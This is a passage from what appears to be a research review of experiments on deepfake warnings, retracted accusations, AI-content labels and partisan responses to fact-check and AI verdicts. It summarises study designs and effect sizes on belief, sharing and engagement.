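*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports two experiments that addressed some of these weaknesses, each with 1,250 British participants. The researchers added to their warning that the content of the video was "likely to be false", and they gave the control group a full account of the case to judge from.

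All participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run that seriously injured a woman. It included a statement from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about dangerous roads and wanted the culprit caught. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed she had seen the crash and named Whittaker as the driver. The control group only read the briefing.

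In both experiments the warning lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt, by about 0.76 SD in one and 0.5 SD in the other (calculated from the published statistics). But warned participants still believed in Whittaker's guilt much more than the control group did. In the second experiment, every group that saw the video scored at least about one SD higher than the group that did not. With samples this large, the remaining effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the case was fictional.

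Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the warning work better by making the witness less believable. In the first experiment she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found listeners trust foreign accents less, but the accusation was more convincing in the Indian accent. The researchers suspect British listeners noticed the flaws of an artificial voice more easily in a familiar accent. In the second experiment a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation weakened her accusation, but it also left less influence for the warning to remove. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 SD for the doctor and 0.27 SD for the fraudster.

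Even together, a warning and a bad reputation cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unflagged video of the doctor. When the video showed the doctor, the warning alone cut the effect by roughly a third, again calculated from the published statistics. That is barely half the 63% reduction calculated from Clark and Lewandowsky's figures, and it comes from many more people. Real labels probably reduce the effect by less than either estimate, since these participants had to look at a full-screen warning for at least five seconds.

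Spearing and colleagues explain the persistence by the gap in the mental model. Somebody drove the car, and the briefing offers no other suspect.

### Do retracted accusations stick to a person?

If a retracted falsehood keeps its influence because removing it leaves a gap in an explanation, falsehoods about someone's character should be easier to correct than falsehoods about an unsolved crime, since people can make sense of a person without any particular misdeed. Mickelberg and colleagues tested falsehoods about character in three experiments, each with about 300 Americans. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. One was damning, saying either that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, that he had kicked his dog hard in the head, or that he had cut down a tree his neighbours loved. Some participants later read a plain retraction. Everyone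 then rated how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

In the experiments about the affair and the tree, the researchers found no reliable difference between people who had read the retraction and people who had never read the accusation, which they describe as full discounting. In the experiment about the dog, they found a small remaining difference, which they describe as continued influence.

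The results for the affair and the dog are more alike than that description suggests. The affair lowered John's likeability by 0.74 points without a retraction and 0.15 points with one. The dog lowered it by 1.51 and 0.31 points. About a fifth of the damage remained in both cases, but only in the dog experiment was that remainder large enough to detect in a sample of that size. In the tree experiment, none of the damage remained. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested whether the leftover effects in the affair and tree experiments were small enough to call negligible, but the tests were inconclusive. Retraction clearly removed most of the harm, but it may not have removed all of it.

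Unlike a deepfake label, these retractions stated outright that John had not done the thing, which may partly explain why they worked better than the warnings about Carter and Whittaker.

Politicians seem to recover less well than John. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed American participants simulated social media posts about 27 fictional candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation, such as bribery or sexual harassment, which a reputable news source then refuted. Participants still rated these candidates lower than candidates nobody had accused, by 0.56 SD in the first experiment and 0.50 SD in the second. Two days after the second experiment, the gap was 0.27 SD, and participants were also somewhat less likely to say they would vote for the cleared candidates.

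Neither standard explanation fits this result well. The refutations explained how each false accusation had arisen, through a misunderstanding or a deliberate invention, so they left no obvious gap. The effect also persisted in cases where participants correctly recognised both the accusation and its refutation. Cohen and colleagues suspect that emotion plays a part. After two days, people remembered accusations better than neutral posts on the same topics, while refutations had no such advantage. Mickelberg's participants also had only one man to think about, whereas Cohen's had to keep track of 27 candidates, which is more like following an election on social media.

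### Fakes of real politicians

Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer and two colleagues tested deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They ran the experiments in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). Participants watched either a genuine speech or a manipulated one. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. The researchers surveyed the participants again two and five days later.

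Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Their views on the issues did not change, so Americans did not come to see the riot more favorably. Seeing the Pelosi fake twice damaged her reputation further without making the video more believable.

Viewers who give a deepfake a low believability rating may not have noticed that it is fake. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025), people explained in their own words why they distrusted a political deepfake. When its message was plausible, they mostly said it was because the politician was insincere. Someone who watches the fake Pelosi video and thinks "I don't believe her" has not judged the video to be fake.

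The 2026 experiments also tested two countermeasures. Some participants saw a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. It made them believe the footage even less but did nothing to repair the politician's reputation. Others read media literacy advice before the video on how to question sources and spot fabricated news, which had almost no effect. A fact-check may have added little for viewers who already doubted the video.

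By the final survey, most of the damage had faded in both countries. In Cohen's study, by contrast, the harm was no smaller after two days than after half an hour, but five days may be long enough for it to wear off. A fake released two days before an election would affect the vote before the damage faded. In a real campaign, opponents would also keep bringing the fake up.

### How much of this is motivated?

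Motivated reasoning cannot be the whole cause, because people with no stake in the answer show the effect too. *Misinformation and Its Correction*, a research review by Wittenberg and Berinsky, notes that continued influence occurs even among people without strong prior attitudes. The warehouse fire was not a partisan subject, and John Carter had no known party. Cohen and colleagues left party out of their candidates' profiles almost entirely. They found that Republicans and Democrats held on to refuted accusations equally, although Republicans did worse on a separate test of telling true headlines from false ones. People who said they relied on intuition were more affected, as were younger people and those who knew less about how digital media work.

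The Hameleers result conflicts with a simple theory of wishful belief. Pelosi's and Buma's supporters had the strongest motive to dismiss a damaging fake, yet their opinions of the politician fell the most. Part of the reason is that someone who already rates a politician near the bottom of the scale cannot go much lower. The experiments therefore can't show that opponents were less biased, but they do show that wanting to think well of a politician gave little protection against the fake.

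In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found that flattering falsehoods about politicians hurt the politicians once people learned the truth, whereas false accusations keep some of their original effect. They call this a "punishment effect." A campaign that makes a flattering deepfake of its own candidate may therefore hurt that candidate once viewers find out.

The best evidence for a partisan element comes from Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), which found that negative claims about politicians kept shaping opinions even after an immediate and effective correction. In one case, participants read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and then that he had not. Mickelberg and colleagues report that, after the correction, the claim hurt only candidates from the party the participant opposed. Cohen and colleagues interpret the result more narrowly,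 saying that the effect disappeared when the candidate was from the participant's own party and the participant had also deliberated before judging him.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), helps to reconcile the two accounts because it distinguishes two processes. In one, the accusation leaves a stronger feeling than the correction does, whichever party the politician belongs to. In the other, a person accepts that the claim is false but infers from it that other bad things about the politician are more likely to be true. This reasoning is more common when the claim fits what the person already thinks. A viewer might know that a video of a senator pocketing cash is fake and still take its existence as a sign that the senator is probably corrupt in some way.

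This second process produces a partisan gap even if people have no wish to believe the claim. Someone who sincerely thinks the other party is corrupt will find a retracted accusation against it easier to fit with their other beliefs. Mickelberg and colleagues explain Thorson's result this way. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they suit the audience's worldview, but a worldview includes both loyalties and expectations, so either could explain the finding.

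Zhou and Shen (2024) give motives a larger role in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. They argue that falsehoods spread most on divisive subjects, where people have usually taken sides already and a correction threatens their identity or their standing with friends. They predict that falsehoods will persist more on political topics than on neutral ones, and more among conservatives than liberals. Their article is theoretical and has no new data, and Cohen's experiments do not support the second prediction, at least for candidates without a party. The motive need not be partisan. *Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences* describes a hypothetical voter who opposes a candidate of their own party because of his race. A false scandal gives this voter a respectable reason for that opposition, and therefore a motive to dismiss the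 correction.

A cleaner test could assign people to teams at random, as Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did. If viewers then discounted a flagged deepfake less when it shamed the rival team, prior knowledge could not be the reason. Until researchers run such a test, the safest reading is that most of the lingering influence in these experiments is unmotivated, and that partisanship adds an unknown amount. This is a problem for platforms and regulators because the effect isn't confined to partisans. A more accurate detector would not have helped the warned viewers of John Carter's confession, since the warning was already correct. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes, so that fewer people see them.

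## How much do AI labels change belief, persuasion and engagement?

In the experiments with fake confessions, participants read a warning before the video began. On social media, a label is usually a short notice attached to a post, which people can easily scroll past. These labels generally make people a little less likely to believe a misleading AI image. They have less effect on whether people say they would share it, and they have hardly made written arguments less persuasive.

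### Belief in misleading images

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. A control group saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. Everyone then did an unrelated distraction task before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

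Taken together, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. A drop of 0.25 SD would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to a level of belief that about 60% of that group exceeded. The warnings that Spearing and colleagues put before their fake witness had two or three times that effect. But the estimate for banners includes people who didn't trust the banner and people who overlooked it, as some participants said they had at first, so it already combines several steps between signal and behaviour. The experiments can't show what share of the image's influence the labels removed, because every participant saw the post.

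The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, but only the difference between "AI-generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, telling people that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 SD on average, and telling them that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.14. A label that did both lowered belief by 0.34 SD, roughly the sum of the two effects.

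Based on these figures, a platform that wants people to disbelieve a misleading AI image should use the combined label. But detectors and watermarks can't establish that an image is misleading, so they can justify only the weaker "AI-generated" label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a somewhat larger effect among 877 German Instagram users surveyed in April 2025. Participants saw twelve mostly political posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with real news photographs, and judged whether the event in each picture had taken place. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the event had taken place by 0.27 SD, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28 SD. These similar results are weak evidence about how process labels compare with harm labels, because the small print under "Misleading" also told people that the image was AI-generated.

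By contrast, *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) reports two experiments in which AI labels on political images had no effect on how truthful people thought the images were. The labels did make people think humans had played a smaller part in creating the images, even when the images weren't AI-generated. The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Asking whether a pictured event took place is close to asking whether the picture is real, but people can think a political image makes a true point however it was made.

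### Intended sharing

In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the labels taken together lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing the post by 0.15 SD in the first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second. The plain "AI-generated" label lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.07 SD, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero, though the data are consistent with a modest effect of up to 0.15 SD in one experiment and 0.18 SD in the other. Forgetting can't explain why the labels affected sharing less than belief, because participants answered the sharing question right after seeing the post and the belief question only after the distraction.

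A more likely explanation is that many people share a post for reasons that don't depend on whether it's true. Suppose 10 of every 100 viewers would share a certain fake, 4 because they think it's real and 6 because it's funny. If a label convinces 2 of those 4 that it's fake and they don't share it, belief among the 4 falls by half, but total sharing falls by only a fifth, from 10 to 8.

Harm labels may do better because people expect more damage to their reputation when they share something marked as harmful. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this explanation, though they did not measure sharing. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "False" and "Manipulated" reduced intended sharing. So did "Artificial", a label that mentioned digital alteration but not deceit, so concern for reputation can't fully explain the effect. In the second experiment, the effects on engagement were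 smaller, and many were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that harm labels reduce sharing therefore comes mainly from one experiment from October 2023.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured engagement by whether readers chose to sign up for a news outlet's newsletter. They gave 2,870 British adults a real article from the outlet about protests in California, with either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI version, and with or without a line stating the picture's source. The sign-up rate was 36.5% with the uncredited photograph and between 37% and 39.3% in the other three groups.

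The label may have had little chance to work because people were so unsure whether the picture was real. Of those who saw the real photograph with the agency's credit under it, 43% later said it was AI-generated. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right. But the researchers could not assign that belief at random, and the gap may partly reflect existing dislike of the outlet, if readers who disliked it were quicker to suspect it of using AI.

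### Why a label matters less for an argument

The clearest case of a label failing to reduce persuasion involves text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of the participants given an author label, 92% believed it.

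The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about as much with the AI label as without it. The estimated increase was 0.11 points larger with the label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed only about 18% of the messages' effect. The label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or on whether they would share them.

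Readers accepted this label, but it gave them little reason to change their minds, so they didn't need a motive to ignore it. A picture offered as evidence is different because its value depends on how it was made. For example, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Someone might put the chance of such an explosion at 1% and think a photograph like this is 50 times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. Seeing the picture would then move the odds from 1:99 to 50:99, or about 34%. If the person later learns that software generated the picture from a written prompt, the picture is about as likely to exist whether or not there was an explosion. The factor of 50 drops to roughly 1, and the estimate should return to about 1%.

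If someone argues that drugs should be imported because they cost less abroad, the argument's soundness depends on the prices and on whether the conclusion follows from them. It doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. But when readers have to take the author's word for the facts, an AI label can legitimately lower their confidence.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. A note at the end saying that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it. The accuracy effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation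 of generative AI, which suggests that labels may have less effect as people become familiar with the technology.

The contrast between pictures and arguments comes from separate experiments that also differed in other ways. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI author an "expert", which no platform label does. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views and asked the model for arguments based on evidence. A label might therefore weaken a personal story more, because the story depends on someone having lived it. A label can also change opinions of whoever used the AI. Scott Brennen's team at New York University found that AI labels on political advertisements hurt the candidates who ran them, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

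### True posts with AI images, and posts without labels

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, so they could not tell whether the labels improved discernment or just made people more sceptical. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) included true posts as well. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, judged 24 posts. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and each set had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. For a third group, some AI images were missing labels and some real photographs were wrongly marked as AI-generated.

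Participants accepted false claims with AI images in 17.9% of judgements when the images were unlabelled and 15.1% when they were labelled. The researchers' published statistical model implies that, for a typical participant and post, labelling also lowered belief in true claims with AI images from about 45% to 40% and raised belief in false claims with human-made pictures from about 28% to 32%. These effects cancelled out the gain, and discernment fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41.

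People seem to have taken the label as evidence that the claim was false. It couldn't help them judge claims in this experiment, because AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often. The researchers had to create that balance by rewriting the captions of misleading posts to make them true. In a feed where AI pictures mostly accompany falsehoods, doubting labelled posts would help. On the figures above, a label prevents about 3 mistaken beliefs per 100 false posts with AI images and causes about 5 mistaken rejections per 100 true ones. If both errors matter equally, and leaving aside posts with human-made pictures, labels improve accuracy when more than about two-thirds of the claims that come with AI images are false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think the harm to real news is small for now, since few outlets illustrate their reports with realistic AI images.

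*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result for true posts from a much larger pair of experiments. Among 11,044 people judging political news posts, labels lowered both belief in posts with AI images and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Sanderson and colleagues found no change in perceived truth, as with their other images. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. Perhaps some readers consider AI impartial on scientific questions, but that would not explain why they trusted the correct posts less.

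The penalty on true posts may come partly from readers misunderstanding the label. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted accurate headlines labelled as AI-generated, partly because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. Explaining the use of AI might therefore help. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet explained that it had used them to protect someone's privacy, though they still trusted it somewhat less than an outlet that used photographs.

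Labels could also backfire, because people who expect platforms to label fakes may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. The 11,044-person study found that labelling only some of the content made the rest seem more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled three of the six AI images and found that unlabelled pictures gained 0.057 SD in perceived authenticity, about a fifth of what the labelled ones lost. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall change for unlabelled AI images. They argue that seeing labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general, and that these two effects offset each other.

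The studies agree more when real photographs and unlabelled fakes are considered separately, and their main remaining disagreement is over the fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear gain only for real photographs, where believing the picture is correct. For unlabelled fakes, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance, and they warn that their sample was too small to settle the matter. Höltervennhoff and colleagues show that trust in real photographs can still do harm when a genuine picture has a false caption.

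Even a pessimistic reading leaves labels useful at moderate coverage. Pawelczyk and colleagues rated authenticity from 0 to 1, and on that scale an "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.091 while unlabelled images gained 0.019. Suppose unlabelled fakes gain the full 0.019, and platforms label 33% of deepfakes, the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in risky contexts. The average change across all fakes is then

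0.33 × (−0.091) + 0.67 × 0.019 = −0.017.

Labels still reduce belief in fakes overall, but by less than a fifth of what full coverage would achieve. At about 17% coverage, slightly above Instagram's level in March 2026, the drop in belief in labelled fakes equals the rise in belief in unlabelled ones. This assumes that coverage doesn't affect how much people trust unlabelled images, but rarer labels would probably create less false confidence.

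### Evidence from surveys and from platforms

Almost all of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show people posts and ask what they would do. The table lists the average effects of an AI label compared with no label, unless noted otherwise.

| Study | Sample | Medium | Outcome and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 3,223 Americans | Misleading AI images | Belief −0.14 SD; intended sharing −0.04 SD (not significant) |
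| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | 4,356 Americans | Misleading AI images | Belief −0.34 SD with a combined process and harm label; intended sharing −0.07 SD with a process label alone (not significant) |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Germans | Instagram-style posts | Perceived authenticity −0.27 SD; unlabelled images +0.057 SD |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | News posts with images | Belief in false claims with AI images 17.9% → 15.1%; less belief in true ones |
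| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 people | Political news posts | Less belief and willingness to share, even for true claims |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Two online experiments | Political images | Lower perceived human involvement; no effect on perceived truth or engagement |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | Written policy arguments | Policy support +0.11 points out of 100 (not significant) |
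| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | News article | Perceived accuracy −0.163 on a five-point scale; no effect on policy support |
| Adena and colleagues | 2,870 British adults | News article with a picture | No significant effect on newsletter sign-ups |

Surveys probably overstate how much labels change belief, because a participant who sees one post at a time is more likely to notice a label than someone scrolling through hundreds. They could understate the effect on engagement. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses on TikTok before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The analysis covered 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure got 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer comments and shares combined, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, from the newsletter Science Says.

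The surveys could easily have missed a drop of that size, so this need not contradict them. Creators may also have used AI for different kinds of posts, or disclosed it selectively, so the label may not have caused the whole difference. But Carney and colleagues also found a drop in eight experiments. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School found one too, and it was largest for emotional content, according to Sørensen in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

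The reason for the drop limits how far it applies to political fakes. Carney and colleagues found that viewers engaged less because they felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made little effort, not because they doubted the quality of the content or disliked AI. The drop was smaller when the disclosure suggested that using the AI had taken work. Someone who passes on an anonymous clip mocking a politician may feel no connection to its maker in the first place. A randomised trial on a large knowledge-sharing platform, registered as *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags on Knowledge Dissemination*, is designed to measure clicks and likes under different labels while holding content quality constant. That would separate the effect of a label from the habits of the creators who choose to use one.

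## Do partisans accept a verdict of fake or real that they dislike?

An AI label that lowers belief in fakes by 0.2 SD on average could work well on viewers who dislike what a fake shows and not at all on viewers who enjoy it, and the second group matters most to the strong thesis. Researchers can check for this by giving people the same verdict about congenial and uncongenial content.

Suppose a party's supporters think a video that embarrasses the other party is 60% likely to be real, and one that embarrasses their own party is 30% likely. A detector then reports that both are fake, and it is reliable enough that the odds of each being real should fall to a quarter of what they were. The table shows what the supporters might believe afterwards.

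| How supporters treat the verdict | Video embarrassing the other party | Video embarrassing their own party |
|---|---|---|
| Before any verdict | 60% | 30% |
| They give both verdicts full weight | 27% | 10% |
| They give the unwelcome verdict half weight | 43% | 10% |
| They ignore the unwelcome verdict | 60% | 10% |

In every row, the supporters are more willing to believe the video that embarrasses the other party, so a partisan gap after a verdict doesn't show that they ignored it. Their response would support the strong thesis only if they ignored the verdict altogether, and would fit the weak one if they gave it half weight. The size of a drop can also mislead. Supporters who treat both verdicts alike lower their belief by 33 points for one video and 20 for the other, because they believed the first more to begin with.

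### Warnings from fact-checkers people distrust

The largest body of evidence on unwelcome verdicts concerns warning labels on false news stories. Platforms such as Facebook have based these labels on the work of human fact-checkers, whom Republicans trust less than Democrats do. If people ignore verdicts from a source they consider hostile, the labels should fail with people who distrust fact-checkers.

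Cameron Martel and David Rand tested fact-checker warning labels on 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). In 21 experiments, participants rated how accurate headlines were or how likely they were to share them. Some saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and others saw no warnings. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

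Warnings still affect distrustful people, but less. Even if everyone who saw a fake were this distrustful, a warning would keep nearly half of its usual effect on belief and about two-thirds of its effect on sharing. Distrust may not reduce the effect on sharing at all. In an earlier analysis, Martel (2023) found that distrust weakened the labels' effect on belief but found no evidence that it weakened their effect on sharing.

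Martel and Rand suggest several reasons people might heed a source they say they distrust. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. Others may accept that fact-checkers are competent but object to their choice of stories. A warning may also prompt people to reread the headline and find their own reasons to doubt it, much as Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers searched a flagged video for flaws.

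People can distrust fact-checkers without wanting a particular story to be true. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) varied both who issued the warning and which side the story favoured. They showed 110 liberals and 106 conservatives political headlines laid out as Facebook posts. The false headlines carried either no warning or a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker", names that signalled a liberal or conservative leaning.

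Warnings from both fact-checkers lowered belief in the false headlines, especially when the headline suited the participant's politics. The strong thesis predicts the opposite. But people probably believed these headlines more to begin with, so the larger drop doesn't show that they gave unwelcome warnings more weight. The Blue Fact-Checker was especially effective when it told conservatives that a pro-liberal story was false. Perhaps they found it credible because it was ruling against its own side, but they also had reason to like the verdict.

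Other researchers have found that partisans discount unwelcome fact-checks. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-checks of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims lowered belief in those claims among both his supporters and Hillary Clinton's, but less among his. They also cite the best-known evidence that corrections can backfire, a 2010 study in which a correction made some conservatives more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Later researchers have rarely seen this "backfire effect", and a 2020 review concluded that it is not robust.

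### Labelled deepfakes of a president

All of those participants judged written headlines. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, used videos of Joe Biden, who was then president. Their 204 American participants (average age 22) watched 51 short clips. In 27 of them, a deepfake Biden made statements the researchers invented, such as a call to defund every police force in America. A line of text under each clip said either "Deepfake" or "actual video". Participants later read the statements and tried to recall which label each had carried.

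Participants correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips. Republicans found the invented statements more believable than Democrats did, so they had more reason to forget or overlook the "Deepfake" labels. Yet recall did not differ significantly by party or political ideology.

According to the paper's abstract, Republicans and people who disliked Biden did better, but the comparisons between parties don't support the claim about Republicans. Dislike of Biden predicted better recall of the deepfakes only in a statistical model that also included people's news habits and how believable they found the statements. People who found the statements more believable were worse at telling the deepfakes from the real clips afterwards (correlation of −0.37), whichever party they supported.

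These results make it less likely that partisans fail to take in a label they dislike, but they can't show whether partisans accept the label. Someone could remember that a clip was a deepfake and still think it captured what Biden really wanted. Only about 56 of the participants were Republicans, and nobody watched the clips without labels.

### An AI score next to the news

Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* came closer to testing how people use a detector. He recruited 76 participants through the experimental laboratory of LUISS university in Rome, and they made 2,277 judgements about whether short news items were true or false. They could earn five euros for a correct answer in each of three phases, which gave them a reason to use any helpful information. In the first phase, people had written all the items. In the second, ChatGPT had written the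 false ones, though participants didn't know this. In the third, each item came with a sentence giving the probability, according to an AI, that it was true.

Participants got 81.8% of the items right in the first phase, 83.8% in the second and 80.4% in the third, so the AI score brought no visible improvement. They wrongly rejected more true news in the third phase than in the second (12.3% of all judgements, up from 8.3%), though the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They accepted about as much false news as before.

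Manghi also measured, on an index from −1 to 1, how strongly each participant's politics pushed them towards the wrong answer on each item. The index is high when a false item supports the participant's views or a true item contradicts them, and low when the participant's views favour the correct answer. Each one-point rise in the index went with 6.3 percentage points more errors in the first phase and about 15 points more in the third. People's mistakes followed their politics more closely when they could see an AI verdict.

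The design allows other explanations for this result, which otherwise looks like good evidence for the strong thesis. All participants went through the phases in the same order, and no group judged the third phase's items without the AI scores. Those items may have been harder, or participants may have grown tired. The topics also changed, with items about LGBT rights and gender identity rising from 7% of the second phase to 36% of the third. Manghi adjusted for each topic's average difficulty, but not for the possibility that politics affects answers more on some topics than on others.

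Participants also had little reason to rely on the scores. Manghi told them that an AI had produced the scores, but not that it was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or how accurate it was. In the earlier experiment by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, people knew how often the TRUE or FALSE signal was right, and they used it fairly well. Ignoring a score of unknown quality can be reasonable and doesn't require a political motive.

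Manghi then asked whether participants distrusted the AI selectively, ignoring it mainly when it contradicted their politics. They made about 26 percentage points more errors when the score was close to 50% than when it was more decisive, and this difference did not depend significantly on how congenial the item was. He concludes that they discounted weak scores regardless of politics. But a score near 50% gives almost no information about whether an item is true, so people who set it aside haven't necessarily distrusted the AI. The estimate of how the difference varies with congeniality is also very imprecise. It is compatible with up to 22 extra points of error for each one-point rise in the index, which would be strong selective distrust.

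His other test gave weak evidence of such selectivity. Scores that strongly favored the right answer seemed to help participants less when their politics favored the wrong one. The result was borderline, and it weakened and lost significance when he adjusted for item characteristics. Manghi clearly shows that a partisan gap in belief persisted when people had an AI verdict. But his experiment is too small, and its phases differ in too many ways, to tell whether participants gave unwelcome verdicts less weight or none.

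### Does it help if the verdict comes from an AI?

People may find it harder to accuse a machine of taking sides. Myojung Chung and colleagues tested this with 645 Americans, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. Participants read a false post about Democrats or Republicans and then a fact-check correcting it. When the fact-check came from human experts, partisans rated it less credible if it cleared the other party of something bad. That bias was significantly smaller when the fact-check came from an AI or a crowd of ordinary users. Human experts were still the most trusted source overall.

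Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw information from Ground News, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning. Those who saw the Ground News labels gave them more weight when the headline matched their own politics. Those who saw ChatGPT's assessments followed them much more evenly across the political spectrum, and their ratings dropped sharply when ChatGPT called a headline from their own side inaccurate.

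The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ground News because its labels described political leaning, which invites a partisan response, while ChatGPT's described accuracy. ChatGPT also chose its labels according to the headlines. Participants might have doubted many of the headlines it called inaccurate even without the label, so their ratings may overstate its influence. Conservatives still responded less than liberals to the label "inaccurate". Even so, a drop in belief after an unwelcome label is evidence against the idea that partisans ignore such verdicts.

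Platforms that attribute warning labels to an AI may reduce partisan bias, but the labels may also have a weaker effect on average. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on sources as mixed, and cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers did more to discourage people from sharing false stories than labels from an AI, the news media or the public.

A source with no obvious political side doesn't remove the gap in belief between claims that support people's politics and claims that challenge them. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes three surveys by Filip Kiil of Copenhagen Business School, in which more than 4,100 Danish voters judged factual claims about immigration. In the first survey, the claims came from politicians, and people were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe those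 that supported their politics than those that challenged them. In the third, Kiil randomly attributed the claims to politicians or neutral experts, and people judged claims that supported their politics more favourably with either source. This doesn't show that people ignored the experts, who may have raised belief in both kinds of claim.

### Real footage that people would rather reject

Partisans can also dislike a verdict that something is real, which a provenance record might provide. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), partisans often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

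Researchers surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In their first experiment, a fabricated scandal about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text. In the second, the same people looked through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes.

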